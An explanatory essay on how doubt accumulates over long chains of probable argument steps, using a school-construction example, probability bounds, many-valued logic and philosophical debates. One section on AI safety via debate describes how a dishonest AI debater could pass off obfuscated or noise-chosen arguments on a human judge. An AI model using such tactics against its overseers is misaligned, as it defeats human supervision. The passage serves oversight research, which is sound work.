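# How uncertainty compounds over long chains of individually probable argument steps

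## Ten steps at 90 percent and the question of how to score them

An argument uses claims to support a conclusion. Many arguments in science, law and everyday planning depend on a long list of claims all being true, so a small doubt about each claim can leave a large doubt about the whole argument. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have proposed several ways of scoring such arguments, which can give very different results. The disagreement has had practical relevance since 2018, when AI researchers proposed that people supervise powerful AI systems by judging arguments between the systems.

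Suppose a contractor argues that a new school will open in September. His argument works only if ten conditions all hold, including that the building permit arrives by January, the soil is free of contamination, and the steel comes before the roofers do. A school board member has looked into each condition and gives each a probability of 0.9. How much should she trust the whole argument?

She might score the argument 0.9 under the weakest-link rule, since a chain is as strong as its weakest link and no link here is weaker than 0.9. Under the product rule, she would instead multiply the ten probabilities, which gives 0.349. Out of a hundred such projects, about 90 would meet the first condition, 81 the first two, 73 the first three, and only about 35 all ten. She might also set the numbers aside. If a rival firm that badly wants the contract has gone through the argument in front of the board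 and failed to show a fault in any of the ten conditions, the board might accept the argument outright, which amounts to a score of 1.

A board that signs whenever it thinks an argument is more likely to hold than not would sign at 0.9 or 1 and refuse at 0.35. The gap widens as the argument gets longer. With twenty conditions, the weakest link is still 0.9, but the product is 0.12. This fall in the probability that all the steps hold as their number grows is called conjunctive dilution.

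The figure of 0.35 is exact only if the conditions are independent, or if the board member estimated each 0.9 assuming the earlier conditions had held. A hard winter could delay both the steel and the roofers, and conditions that tend to fail together also tend to hold together. If she doesn't know how the conditions are related, she can conclude only that the probability that they all hold is between 0 and 0.9.

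### Steps, probabilities and conjunctive arguments

A step is one claim or inference that an argument relies on. The inferences are easy to forget. The contractor relies on his ten conditions and on the inference that a school which meets all ten will open on time. In the example, that inference is certain. If the board gave it a probability of only 0.9, it would be an eleventh step, and the product would fall to 0.31.

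Walton (1992), in *Rules for Plausible Reasoning*, made room for doubtful inferences by separating conditionals that hold without exception from conditionals that hold only in typical cases, and he let the second kind carry a value below 1. One of his examples has two premises at 0.8 and 0.6 and an inference at 0.4. The weakest link gives the conclusion 0.4. Multiplying all three gives about 0.19, so the two rules already differ by a factor of two in an argument this short. (Walton's numbers rate plausibility, the weight of presumption a claim deserves in a discussion, and he did not mean them as probabilities. Whether that excuses them from the laws of probability is part of the quarrel over the weakest-link rule.)

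Probability here means degree of belief, because the school board has no long series of identical permits and soils in which to count successes. The board member's 0.9 is her confidence that this permit will come by January, so she would consider it fair to bet nine dollars against one that it will. If she is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the claims she rates at 0.9 will turn out true. Her uncertainty about a claim is one minus its probability, which is 0.1 for the permit.

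An argument is conjunctive if it proves its conclusion only when every step holds. The conclusion can still be true if a step fails. If the steel comes late, the contractor's argument fails, but the school may still open in September because he found a second supplier. So 0.35 is the probability that every step holds. The probability that the school opens on time may well be higher, and how much higher depends on what else could make that happen.

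### Linked and convergent support

The calculation assumes that the argument needs all its steps, but many arguments with ten premises don't. Argumentation theorists call an argument "linked" if its premises work only together and "convergent" if each premise supports the conclusion separately. Walton illustrates both with a fire at a university. In the linked version, the premises are that smoke is coming from the university and that if smoke is coming from the university, there is a fire there. Neither premise alone supports the conclusion that there is a fire. In the convergent version, Virgil and Vanessa each sincerely report a fire. If Virgil turns out to be a poor witness, Vanessa's report still supports the conclusion.

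When premises are linked, an opponent does best to attack the weakest, since the argument fails without it. When premises are convergent, Walton sees no point in starting with the weakest, because the strongest would still support the conclusion on its own. He therefore gives a conclusion the value of its least plausible premise when the premises are linked, and at least the value of its most plausible premise when they converge.

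Walton discusses a manual for expert systems (programs that draw conclusions from rules supplied by specialists) that goes further and lets convergent reasons reinforce each other. Two reasons worth A and B combine to A + B − AB. Two witnesses, each of whom would establish the fire with probability 0.9, together bring it to 0.99. Ten would leave a doubt of one in ten billion, whereas the same ten numbers gave the contractor only 35 percent. Adding uncertain premises weakens an argument that needs all of them but strengthens one in which each supports the conclusion separately, so a judge who counts premises without asking how they connect can overrate or underrate the argument. Walton points out that the formula has a weakness, because two lines of support may share a premise. If Vanessa only repeats what Virgil told her, the two should count as one witness.

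Scholars disagree about how to tell linked from convergent support in an actual text. Yu and Zenker (2022), in *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures*, give the example of an argument that a man has been swimming because his swimming suit is wet and his hair is plastered down. Most analysts would call these reasons convergent, which assumes that the wet suit is good enough by itself. But most would also call the wet suit linked with the premise that a wet suit implies swimming, which assumes the opposite. Yu and Zenker conclude that the usual tests require the analyst to judge an argument's strength in order to find its structure, although finding the structure was meant to come first. Hitchcock (2014), in *The Linked-Convergent Distinction*, accepts that for some arguments there may be no fact of the matter. He holds that "linked" and "convergent" primarily describe ways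 in which reasons support a claim, and only by extension kinds of argument.

Scoring a long chain requires only a narrower test of whether the argument still goes through if a given step fails. If the steps are "conjunctive", it does not, but if they are merely "linked", one failure does not necessarily defeat the argument. Hitchcock gives an argument against life on Mars with three premises: life would put the planet's atmosphere in an unstable equilibrium, the atmosphere is not in one, and Mars is an asteroid. He treats the support as linked, yet the third premise is false and the argument still goes through without it.

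An argument can also be classed as convergent and still need every premise. The philosopher James Freeman proposed that premises are linked when they share an element that drops out of the conclusion. *Freeman's Syntactic Criterion for Linkage* (Hitchcock 2015) points out that an argument merely joining its premises with "and" has no such element, so Freeman's criterion makes it convergent. Yet a single false premise ruins it. The contractor's argument is close to this pattern. It is fragile because it needs every step, whether we call it linked or convergent.

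### Debate between AI systems

The rival firm in the example has a counterpart in AI safety research. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work is too complicated to check directly. Two such systems compete in a zero-sum game. Both see a question and state an answer, then they take turns making short statements, and a human who knows and understands less than either of them decides who won. Their hope that this will work depends on a claim they call empirical, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

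Suppose two debaters, Alice and Bob, are arguing before a judge, and Alice gives a false count of the primes below a million. She must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range and how many in the upper half. The two figures must add up to her false total, so at least one of them is false. Bob points to a half with a false count, Alice splits it again, and after about twenty rounds they are arguing over a single number. The judge settles the dispute by checking the addition and testing whether that number is prime.

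Arguments outside mathematics follow the same pattern, but their steps are connected less strictly. In a debate, Alice breaks her claim into subclaims that together are meant to establish it (a decomposition), Bob chooses the subclaim he thinks is false, and they repeat this until the remaining claim is small enough for a person to judge. The simplest way to combine the subclaims is to require all of them to be true, which makes the argument conjunctive. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a classic debate strategy, in which the original claim is correct if all its supporting subclaims are.

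An argument in a debate can be very long, because its length adds little to the judge's work. Irving and colleagues observe that even a sequential argument can become a shallow tree. A debater states what the first half of the argument established, and the debate continues in whichever half is in dispute, so doubling the length adds only one round. A debater who splits every claim into ten, three times, relies on a thousand claims at the bottom level, but the judge looks at only one of them. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras write in conference slides that the human "verifies just one path down the tree." A debater therefore has little reason to be brief, and a question hard enough to need a debate will usually need many subclaims anyway. A thousand independent claims at 0.9 have practically no chance of all being true. At 0.999 each, the chance is about 37 percent, roughly the same as for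 the contractor's ten steps at 0.9.

Even the one path may be too long for the judge to follow. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of a hundred statements whose judge can follow only three at a time. In theory such a judge can still be enough, much as an amateur can referee a game of Go by checking that each move is legal and reading the final score. But they expect that real people may judge less well when they see so little of the debate at once.

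One path can tell the judge something about the other branches because Bob wants to win. If he could find a flaw anywhere in the tree, he would steer the debate there, so the branches he leaves alone are presumably the ones where he found nothing. This is the case for full acceptance, and it is reasonable as long as Bob would find the flaws that exist. Debate researchers know of arguments, which they call obfuscated, that contain flaws he would not find.

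Bob may also have nothing to attack even if he is perfectly competent. The rules in the 2018 proposal let a debater win by exposing one bad point among many good ones. That would be unfair to an argument built from several uncertain pieces of evidence, so Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point. A weak point is then open to attack only if the debater has overstated that confidence. In the school example, the contractor labels each of his ten conditions 0.9, and each label is accurate. His rival cannot fault any of them, yet the chance that all ten hold is only about 35 percent if they are independent. The contractor's mistake, if he has made one, is drawing a confident conclusion from those ten claims. The rival can win only if the rules let him attack that inference and the judge can follow him. Irving and colleagues warn that people often find probabilistic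 arguments difficult to judge.

Irving and colleagues describe a version of the same problem near the end of their paper, where they consider debates about simulations that contain chance. Alice reports the state of the simulation at the end and at the midpoint, Bob says which half is wrong, and they repeat this until they reach a single time step. This works when each state determines the next. When every step involves some noise, a dishonest Alice can choose the noise so that each step looks plausible but the outcome as a whole is extremely improbable. For example, she could report that a simulated fair coin landed heads thirty times in a row, and Bob could not object to any single toss. In some cases he could point to a quantity that drifts in a way random fluctuations should not allow, but Irving and colleagues doubt that such evidence always exists, and they leave the problem open.

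Later work has approached the problem by examining how an argument is broken into subclaims. Li and colleagues propose rules under which Bob can win without refuting any subclaim, by showing that Alice's conclusion depends too heavily on small errors in them. This verdict differs from all three that the school board was considering because it identifies a flaw in the argument's structure without giving the argument a score.

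The board member has two questions to answer, and they call for different kinds of evidence. The first is how strong a chain of steps is, given her confidence in each step and what she knows about how the steps depend on each other. This question would arise even if AI systems did not exist. The second is what she should conclude when an able opponent with every reason to find a flaw has shown her none. An opponent's failure to refute an argument does not verify it. The rival firm may have raised no objection to the soil report because the soil is clean, or because an afternoon's hearing was too short to examine nine hundred pages.

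## What the probabilities of the steps settle about the whole

The school board member has ten estimates of 0.9 and wants one probability for the contractor's whole argument. Probability theory has an exact formula, but using it requires knowing how the conditions depend on each other, and ten separate estimates don't include that information. The estimates alone give her only a range, which is nearly useless for a chain this long.

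### The chain rule

Let A be the claim that the steel arrives on time and B the claim that the roofers do. The probability of B given A is the share of A's probability in which B is also true, or P(A and B) divided by P(A). Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

To add a third condition C, treat "A and B" as a single claim and repeat the step, which gives P(A and B) × P(C given A and B). Substituting the first line yields

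P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

This pattern, called the chain rule, holds for any number of conditions, however they are related. The conditions can be taken in any order, so the board member can start with whichever one makes the later ones easiest to judge.

If she multiplies her unconditional estimates, she uses P(B) where the chain rule uses P(B given A). With two conditions, this is correct only if they are independent, meaning that learning A would not change her confidence in B. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance of a hard winter. In a mild winter, the steel and the roofers will certainly both be on time. In a hard one, each independently has a 50 percent chance of being on time. Each then has a 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9 probability of being on time. Both are on time in every mild winter and a quarter of hard ones, so the probability of both is 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.85,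 but multiplying the unconditional estimates gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If she learns that the steel has arrived on time, a mild winter becomes more likely, and her confidence in the roofers should rise from 0.9 to about 0.944. Using that figure in the chain rule gives 0.9 × 0.944, or about 0.85.

It isn't enough to check the conditions two at a time. Toss two fair coins and consider three claims: the first landed heads, the second landed heads, and the two landed differently. Each has a probability of one half, and any two of them are independent, so multiplying gives one eighth. But the three can never be true together. The product is reliable only if each claim is independent of all the earlier ones taken jointly. (With three or more claims the errors can also cancel, so that the product comes out right by luck.)

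### The range when the dependence is unknown

Suppose the board member has no idea how the conditions are related. All ten together can't be more probable than any one of them, so the smallest step probability is a ceiling. For the floor, note that the conjunction fails only if at least one condition fails. That is most probable when no two failures ever occur together, and then its probability is the sum of the separate uncertainties. Writing p for the probability of a step and u for its uncertainty:

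max(0, 1 − (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)) ≤ P(all steps hold) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

These are the Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds. Gilio and Sanfilippo (2020), in *Compound conditionals, Fréchet-Hoeffding bounds, and Frank t-norms*, prove that nobody can tighten them without further information if the claims are logically independent, even if they are conditional. If one claim logically implies another, for example, the implied one adds no doubt of its own. The contractor's ten uncertainties of 0.1 add up to 1, so the range is 0 to 0.9.

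When ten conditions each have a probability of 0.9, the probability that all ten hold can be as high as 0.9 or as low as 0. Suppose the conditions are deliveries to a contractor from ten suppliers. If all ten suppliers use the same railway, and the only danger is a strike with a probability of 0.1, then either everything arrives or nothing does, so the probability that all ten deliveries arrive is 0.9. Now suppose instead that the contractor has money to pay only nine suppliers and chooses at random which one goes unpaid, and only that supplier doesn't deliver. Each delivery still has a probability of 0.9, but exactly one will fail, so an argument that needs all ten is certain to fail.

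A board member who investigated the deliveries one by one would give each a probability of 0.9 in both cases. To tell the cases apart, she would have to ask what the suppliers have in common, and rereading the steel contract wouldn't help. The probability that all ten deliveries are made can also fall between the two extremes. If she thinks the railway case and the missing-money case are equally likely, it is 0.45.

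If the board member picks a number outside the range, she can end up accepting a set of bets that loses her money whatever happens. Edgington (1995) makes this kind of argument, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, in *The Logic of Uncertainty*. In Edgington's example, someone thinks each of three horses is as likely as not to win, accepts a bet on each that looks favourable, and loses £8 whichever horse wins. Suppose the board member gives two conditions 0.9 each but gives their conjunction only 0.7, below the minimum of 0.8. At her own prices, she would pay 90 cents for each of two tickets that pay a dollar if their condition holds, and she would sell for 70 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if both hold. She is then out $1.10. If both conditions hold, she collects two dollars and pays one. If only one holds, she collects one dollar and pays nothing. She therefore loses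 ten cents in either case, and $1.10 if neither condition holds.

### Adams's theorem

The board cares less about the ten conditions than about the conclusion that the school will open on time. The philosopher Ernest Adams found what the probabilities of premises guarantee about a conclusion, and Edgington credits him with first recognising its importance, in work published in 1966 and 1975. An argument is valid if its premises can't all be true while its conclusion is false. Adams's theorem, the uncertainty-sum bound, is that the conclusion of a valid argument is no more uncertain than its premises' uncertainties added up:

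u(conclusion) ≤ u(A₁) + u(A₂) + … + u(Aₙ)

Since the argument is valid, the conclusion can be false only if at least one premise is false, so the conclusion's uncertainty is at most the probability that at least one premise is false. With two premises, that probability is u(A₁) + u(A₂) minus the probability that both are false, because the sum counts the overlap twice. It is therefore at most u(A₁) + u(A₂). The same reasoning covers a third premise if the first two are treated as one claim, and each further premise can be added in the same way. The proof does not assume that the premises are independent.

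Edgington illustrates the middle step with a matchbox of length 1 and two broken matches of lengths 0.9 and 0.8. Laid lengthwise in the box, the matches must overlap by at least 0.7 and can overlap by at most 0.8. Their lengths represent the probabilities of two premises, and the overlap represents the probability that both are true. If a valid argument has two premises that are each 99 percent probable, its conclusion is therefore at least 98 percent probable, which is why people who reason from two or three highly probable premises rarely go wrong.

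The guarantee disappears if the argument is not valid. Edgington illustrates this with two examples. Suppose you are 90 percent sure that Mary will get a higher mark than John in a test and 80 percent sure that John will get a higher mark than Sue. You must then be at least 70 percent sure that Mary will get a higher mark than Sue. But if Mary is 90 percent likely to beat John at tennis, and John is 80 percent likely to beat Sue, you can consistently have any degree of confidence that Mary will beat Sue, since Mary can beat John and John can beat Sue while Sue beats Mary.

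Adams and Levine (1975), in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, give a partial converse. If an argument needs every one of its premises, the conclusion's uncertainty can be as high as the sum of the premises' uncertainties, or 1 if the sum is larger. So if each premise has an uncertainty of ε, guaranteeing the conclusion a probability above zero requires either fewer than 1/ε premises or some redundancy. Kyburg (2013), in *Probabilistic Acceptance*, draws a practical rule from the same arithmetic. A person who accepts single claims at 1 − ε may accept whatever follows from k of them at 1 − kε. If the board accepts conditions at 0.99, it can accept whatever follows from ten of them at 0.9.

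A conclusion can be much more probable if it doesn't need every premise to be true. Adams and Levine imagine a telephone survey in which each of a thousand reports that a person is a Democrat has an uncertainty of 0.02. The conclusion that all thousand are Democrats needs every report to be right. The uncertainties add up to 20, so the floor on its probability is zero, and even if errors are independent the probability is below two in a billion. The conclusion that more than 900 are Democrats can fail only if at least 100 reports are wrong. The expected number of wrong reports is 20, so the probability that 100 or more are wrong is at most 0.2, and the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.8 however the errors are related. Adams and Levine point out that this floor is still much lower than intuition suggests, and much lower than the floor for independent errors.

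Adams and Levine regard independence as an inductive assumption, a claim about the world that doesn't follow from logic. They call valid arguments that have no guaranteed probability without it "deceptively deductive." The contractor's argument is one of these, because ten conditions at 0.9 each guarantee no probability above zero for the whole. His figure of 35 percent also depends on an assumption he never listed, that the winters, suppliers and railways are independent of one another.

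The theorem sets a lower bound on the probability of the conclusion, but no upper bound. A lower bound of zero therefore means only that this argument, with these estimates and no information about how they are related, gives the board no assurance that the school will be on time. It is not evidence that the school will be late.

### Counting a doubtful inference as a premise

Adams's theorem applies to valid arguments, and few arguments outside mathematics are valid as they stand. The usual fix is to add the inference as a premise, such as "if the ten conditions hold, the school will open on time." The argument is then valid, and any doubt about the inference becomes doubt about that premise. *Uncertain Inferences and Uncertain Conclusions* shows that all of an argument's uncertainty can in principle be moved into its premises, but objects that people do not actually argue this way.

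The new premise needs a number, and there are two candidates. One is the probability that it is not the case that the conditions all hold and the school opens late. The other is the probability that the school opens on time given that the conditions hold. Pfeifer, in *On argument strength*, argues for the second, partly because experiments suggest that people understand uncertain conditionals that way. Call this conditional probability x, and let y be the probability that all the conditions hold. The school can open on time in two ways, with the conditions met or without them. The first way has a probability of xy. Nothing in the argument fixes the second, which could have any probability from 0 to 1 − y. Therefore

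xy ≤ P(conclusion) ≤ xy + 1 − y

In Pfeifer's example, Tweety is a bird with probability 0.9 and can fly with probability 0.8 given that she is a bird. The probability that she can fly then lies between 0.72 and 0.82. The lower bound is slightly higher than the 0.70 obtained by subtracting both uncertainties, 0.1 and 0.2, from 1, because the 0.8 is conditional on her being a bird.

Suppose the school's ten conditions are independent, so that y is 0.349, and the inference has a probability of 0.9. The probability that the school will open on time is then at least 0.31, the figure obtained by counting the inference as an eleventh step, and at most 0.965. Even with independence granted and every estimate exact, the board cannot tell from the argument whether opening on time is unlikely or almost certain. Pfeifer (2019), in *Probability Logic*, says that exact probabilities for the premises usually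 fix only an interval for the conclusion.

### Three rules for "and"

Logicians who study degrees of truth met a similar problem. In many-valued logic, a statement can have any value between 0 and 1, so the logic needs a rule for calculating the value of "A and B" from the values of A and B. Three of the best known rules are the minimum, the product, and a rule named after the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, which adds the two values and subtracts 1, or gives 0 if the result is negative. For a longer chain, the Łukasiewicz rule subtracts the sum of the steps' uncertainties from 1, with a minimum of 0.

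These are the ceiling, the independent case and the floor from the preceding pages. If the values are probabilities, the minimum is right when the other steps fail only in situations where the weakest one fails too. The product is right when the steps are independent. The Łukasiewicz rule is right when the failures overlap as little as possible. Here is how far apart they are for some chains:

| Chain | Łukasiewicz (worst case) | Product (independence) | Minimum (best case) |
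|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps at 0.9 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 5 steps at 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 10 steps at 0.9 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 9 steps at 0.99 and one at 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 10 steps at 0.999 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.999 |

In the first three rows, the interval widens from 0.1 to 0.9 as the chain grows. Wallmann and Kleiter, in *Degradation in Probability Logic*, study the same effect in several common forms of argument, where further premises make the conclusion less precise. The fourth row is more comfortable. When one step carries most of the doubt, the three rules nearly agree, and a judge who scores the chain by its weakest link makes only a small error. The weakest link misleads when many steps share the doubt evenly, as the contractor's do. (The philosopher John Pollock defended the minimum on grounds that have nothing to do with failures coinciding.)

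The three rules belong to a continuous family, the Frank t-norms, which has a single parameter λ:

T(x, y) = log_λ(1 + (λ^x − 1)(λ^y − 1)/(λ − 1))

The formula approaches the minimum as λ goes to 0, the product as λ goes to 1, and the Łukasiewicz rule as λ grows without limit. For two steps at 0.9, a λ of 0.01 gives 0.832 and a λ of 100 gives 0.801. Gilio and Sanfilippo show that, for two logically independent claims, every rule in the family gives a probability that the conjunction could have. A judge could therefore use any of them, but choosing one means guessing the probabilistic dependence between the claims.

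The probability that two claims are both true can't always be calculated from their individual probabilities. For one toss of a fair coin, "the coin landed heads" and "the coin landed tails" each have a probability of one half, and the probability of both is 0. If the second claim instead repeats the first, the probability of both is one half, although each claim still has a probability of one half.

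Gilio and Sanfilippo prove that one can apply the minimum or the product to three logically independent claims and to every pair among them without contradiction, but that the Łukasiewicz rule sometimes produces a contradiction. For example, if eleven conditions each have a probability of 0.9, the rule gives every pair 0.8, which is possible only if no two conditions ever fail together. But eleven failures that never coincide, each with a probability of 0.1, would need a total probability of 1.1. The rule still gives a correct lower bound for any one conjunction, but the whole chain and all its pairs can't be at their lower bounds at once.

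### How long a chain can be

If the steps are independent and equally probable, the probability that all of them are true falls below one half after about 0.69/u steps, where u is the uncertainty of each step. The middle column below gives the exact numbers. The last column, which doesn't assume independence, gives the number of steps at which the lower bound on this probability reaches zero.

| Probability of each step | Steps at which the product first falls below one half | Steps at which the floor reaches zero |
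|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 1,000 |

A chain can therefore be about ten times as long if the doubt about each step is a tenth as large. In every row, the product is between 0.35 and 0.37 at the length in the last column.

A judge can also work backwards from the confidence she wants. To be 90 percent sure that every step holds, she needs each step to be at least this probable:

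| Number of steps | If the steps are independent | If nothing is known about dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9895 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.9989 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 0.99989 | 0.9999 |

The two right-hand columns hardly differ. For ten steps at 0.9, the probability of the whole depended heavily on whether the steps were independent, but a judge who insists on high confidence in the whole can almost ignore that question. If the steps' uncertainties add up to no more than 0.1, the conjunction is at least 90 percent probable however the steps are related.

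The harder problem is that people may be unable to estimate a step that finely. Edgington concedes that people's degrees of belief are usually not very precise, and she asks that interesting results not depend on small numerical differences. The probability of a long chain does depend on them. If a hundred independent steps each have a probability of 0.99, the probability that they all hold is 0.37. It is 0.61 if each step has a probability of 0.995, and 0.90 if each has a probability of 0.999. Few people could explain why they gave a soil report one of those three probabilities and not another.

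## When multiplying the step estimates gives too low an answer

The school board member multiplied ten estimates of 0.9 and got 0.349, which may be too low for any of three reasons. The school might open on time even if one of the conditions fails. Each condition might be more likely to hold when the others do, which would make the probability that all ten hold higher than the product. Or she might have written 0.9 where her evidence supported 0.99, because she felt it was rash to choose a number so close to 1.

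### Reaching the conclusion after a step has failed

In his book *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), the philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued that historical evidence could not make the central Christian doctrines probable enough for anyone to know them by that route. He started from background knowledge that believers and atheists share and estimated the probability of six claims, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

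1. God exists.
2. God would make some kind of revelation to humankind.
3. Jesus's teachings can sensibly be interpreted and extrapolated to the central doctrines.
4. Jesus rose from the dead.
5. In raising Jesus, God endorsed his teachings.
6. Jesus founded a church to interpret his teachings, which still exists and teaches the central doctrines, and God preserves it from error.

The sixth claim entails the doctrines. Plantinga gave the claims probabilities of around 0.8 or 0.9, which he considered generous, and their product was 0.35. He called the effect "dwindling probabilities." He estimated each probability assuming the earlier claims were true, so multiplying them was a correct use of the chain rule and did not require the claims to be independent.

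The product is the probability that all six claims are true. Richard Swinburne, whose historical argument Plantinga was criticising, objects that the doctrines could be true even if some of the claims are false. Swinburne (2004), *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"*, gives the example of a God who raised Jesus without meaning to endorse his teachings, but did endorse the teaching of the church, even though it was not a sensible extrapolation from what Jesus taught. Swinburne doesn't think this is very probable, but says its probability should count towards the doctrines' total probability. Plantinga had acknowledged that the doctrines' probability is at least as high as his product, but didn't take the point further.

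The law of total probability counts every route. For any two claims A and B,

P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) + P(B given not-A) × P(not-A)

The probability of B is the probability that B is true together with A plus the probability that B is true without A. Multiplying along a chain gives only the first. For example, A could be the claim that all ten of the contractor's conditions hold, and B the claim that the school opens on time. If the school has a 30 percent chance of opening on time when some condition fails, the probability of B is 0.349 + 0.3 × 0.651, or about 0.54. A board that signs whenever success is more likely than failure should now sign. The same is true whenever the chance of opening on time despite a failed condition is above about 23 percent.

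The second term helps Swinburne less. Plantinga's line of argument fails with a probability of 0.65. For the doctrines to have an overall probability of 0.9, they would need a probability of about 0.85 even when his argument fails, and hardly anyone would need the argument if they were that probable without it. Some of the claims must also be true for the doctrines to be true. Swinburne notes that the resurrection is one of the central doctrines, so if it did not happen, the doctrines as a whole are not true.

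McGrew (2018), in *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men*, summarises a more damaging reply, which first appeared in 2004. Plantinga treated the probability that God exists, given general background knowledge, as a ceiling on the probability of every claim that depends on God's existence. But a historical argument brings in new evidence, such as the testimony of people who said they had met Jesus after his death. If that testimony supports the resurrection, understood as an act of God, it also supports the existence of God, and so raises the ceiling.

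McGrew compares this to receiving an email from a man in Croatia who wants to discuss philosophy. Before the email arrived, a recipient who had never heard of Croatia would have thought it improbable that Croatians exist, and even less probable that this particular Croatian exists and would write to her. After reading it, she reasonably believes both. If she multiplied by her old probability that Croatians exist, she would conclude that the email probably wasn't from him. Swinburne makes the general point that two claims together can be more probable given new evidence than one of them was without it.

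Plantinga revisited the argument in *Historical Arguments and Dwindling Probabilities* (2006), and Thomas Crisp defended a modified version of it in 2009. Crisp accepts that new evidence can raise the ceiling, but he doubts that the historical evidence raises it far. How far depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if God exists than if God does not. Starting from a probability of one half, a ratio of 2 raises it to 0.67 and a ratio of 100 raises it to 0.99. Crisp sees no principled way to choose between such ratios, since nobody can say how much evidence to expect if God exists. McGrew answers that people can often see that a ratio is very large without knowing either of the two probabilities that make it up, as the recipient of the email does. The dispute is now about the strength of the historical evidence rather than the number of steps.

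### Chains that level off above zero

Clarence Irving Lewis and Hans Reichenbach had argued over the missing term decades earlier, in letters and journals from 1930 to 1952. In *Mind and the World Order* (1929), Lewis held that all knowledge of nature is only probable, but that anything probable must ultimately rest on something certain. Otherwise, he thought, each claim would be merely probable given another, which would be merely probable given a third, and so on without end, and the probability of the original claim would shrink to zero. Reichenbach disagreed. Lewis challenged him to produce an endless chain that gives its conclusion a probability above zero, but Reichenbach never did.

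Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, do produce one. They think Lewis dropped the second term of the law of total probability, a mistake they also find in Bertrand Russell. They take some of their examples from bacteria, so suppose that a bacterium has a certain trait with probability 0.9 if its mother cell had it and 0.3 if its mother cell did not. If p is the probability that the mother had the trait, the daughter has it with probability

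0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.6p

If p is 0.75, this gives 0.75 again. Otherwise, p moves 40 percent of the remaining distance to 0.75 each generation. The table compares this with a trait that a bacterium can get only by inheriting it, so the 0.3 becomes 0.

| Generations | 0.9 and 0.3, ancestor had the trait | 0.9 and 0.3, ancestor lacked it | 0.9 and 0, ancestor had the trait |
|---|---|---|---|
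| 1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.769 | 0.692 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.752 | 0.745 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.12 |

After ten generations, it hardly matters whether the ancestor had the trait. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call this "fading foundations", because the first link loses its influence as the chain grows, while the last claim keeps a definite probability. The last column decays to zero, as Lewis expected, because there the trait can only be inherited through an unbroken line.

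In the first of these lineages, the probability that all ten descendants have the trait is still 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35, if each cell's chance depends only on whether its mother has the trait. The probability that the tenth one has it is 0.75. A judge assessing an argument with the same structure needs the first number if the argument requires every step to be true, and the second if only the last claim matters.

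Atkinson and Peijnenburg find that in nearly all such chains, the final probability settles on a definite value regardless of the starting probability. The exceptions are chains in which each link comes very close to entailing the next. For instance, if each cell had the trait exactly when its mother did, the last cell would be as likely to have it as the first, however long the line.

A probability above zero can still be low. If a bacterium whose mother lacks the trait has it with probability 0.01 instead of 0.3, the probability along the chain settles at about 0.09. The result refutes Lewis, but it gives no general reason to think the conclusion of a long chain is likely. To have such a reason, someone assessing the argument needs an estimate of how likely each claim would be if the one before it were false, and people who present arguments seldom supply one.

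### Several arguments for one conclusion

A conclusion can also be true because a different argument for it holds. Suppose the contractor has three plans for opening the school on time, in a new building, a converted warehouse or rented offices. Any one plan is enough, but it works only if ten independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of 0.9, so it fails with a probability of about 0.651. If the plans are independent, all three fail with a probability of 0.651³, or about 0.28, so at least one works with a probability of about 0.72. With two plans, that probability would be about 0.58, and with five it would be about 0.88.

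The three plans contain thirty uncertain conditions in total. A board member who multiplied the probabilities of all thirty would get 0.04, which is the probability that every plan works, but the plans don't all need to work.

The plans may share conditions, though. If all three need the same permit, the probability that at least one works falls only from 0.72 to 0.69. If they share five of their ten conditions, it falls to 0.55, and if they share all ten, they are effectively a single plan and the probability is back to 0.35. A judge who hears three arguments for a conclusion should therefore look for steps that appear in all of them.

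### Steps that succeed together

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver, of the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, Silver reasoned that Trump would have to survive six stages, with at best a 50 percent chance at each: the free-for-all, heightened scrutiny, Iowa and New Hampshire, winnowing, delegate accumulation and the endgame. Multiplying six 50 percent chances gives one in 64, or about 1.6 percent. A month later, according to New America's *Democracy's Revenge* (2016), Silver put the chance at about 5 percent.

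Stronger evidence against the 2 percent estimate than Trump's victory came in late March 2016, when he had passed the first four stages. Two more stages at 50 percent each would have left him with a 25 percent chance of the nomination, but prediction markets (where people bet on events, so that prices reflect estimated probabilities) gave him 75 percent. His victory alone does not prove the estimate wrong, since things with a 2 percent chance happen one time in fifty.

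Silver's numbers left no room for learning about the candidate. A simple model shows how much that can matter. Suppose that before the contest there is a 20 percent chance that Trump is an unusually effective campaigner, who would survive each stage with probability 0.9, and an 80 percent chance that he is an ordinary one, who would survive each with probability 0.4. His overall chance at any one stage, judged in advance, is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, or exactly 50 percent. But the probability that he survives all six is

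0.2 × 0.9⁶ + 0.8 × 0.4⁶ ≈ 0.11

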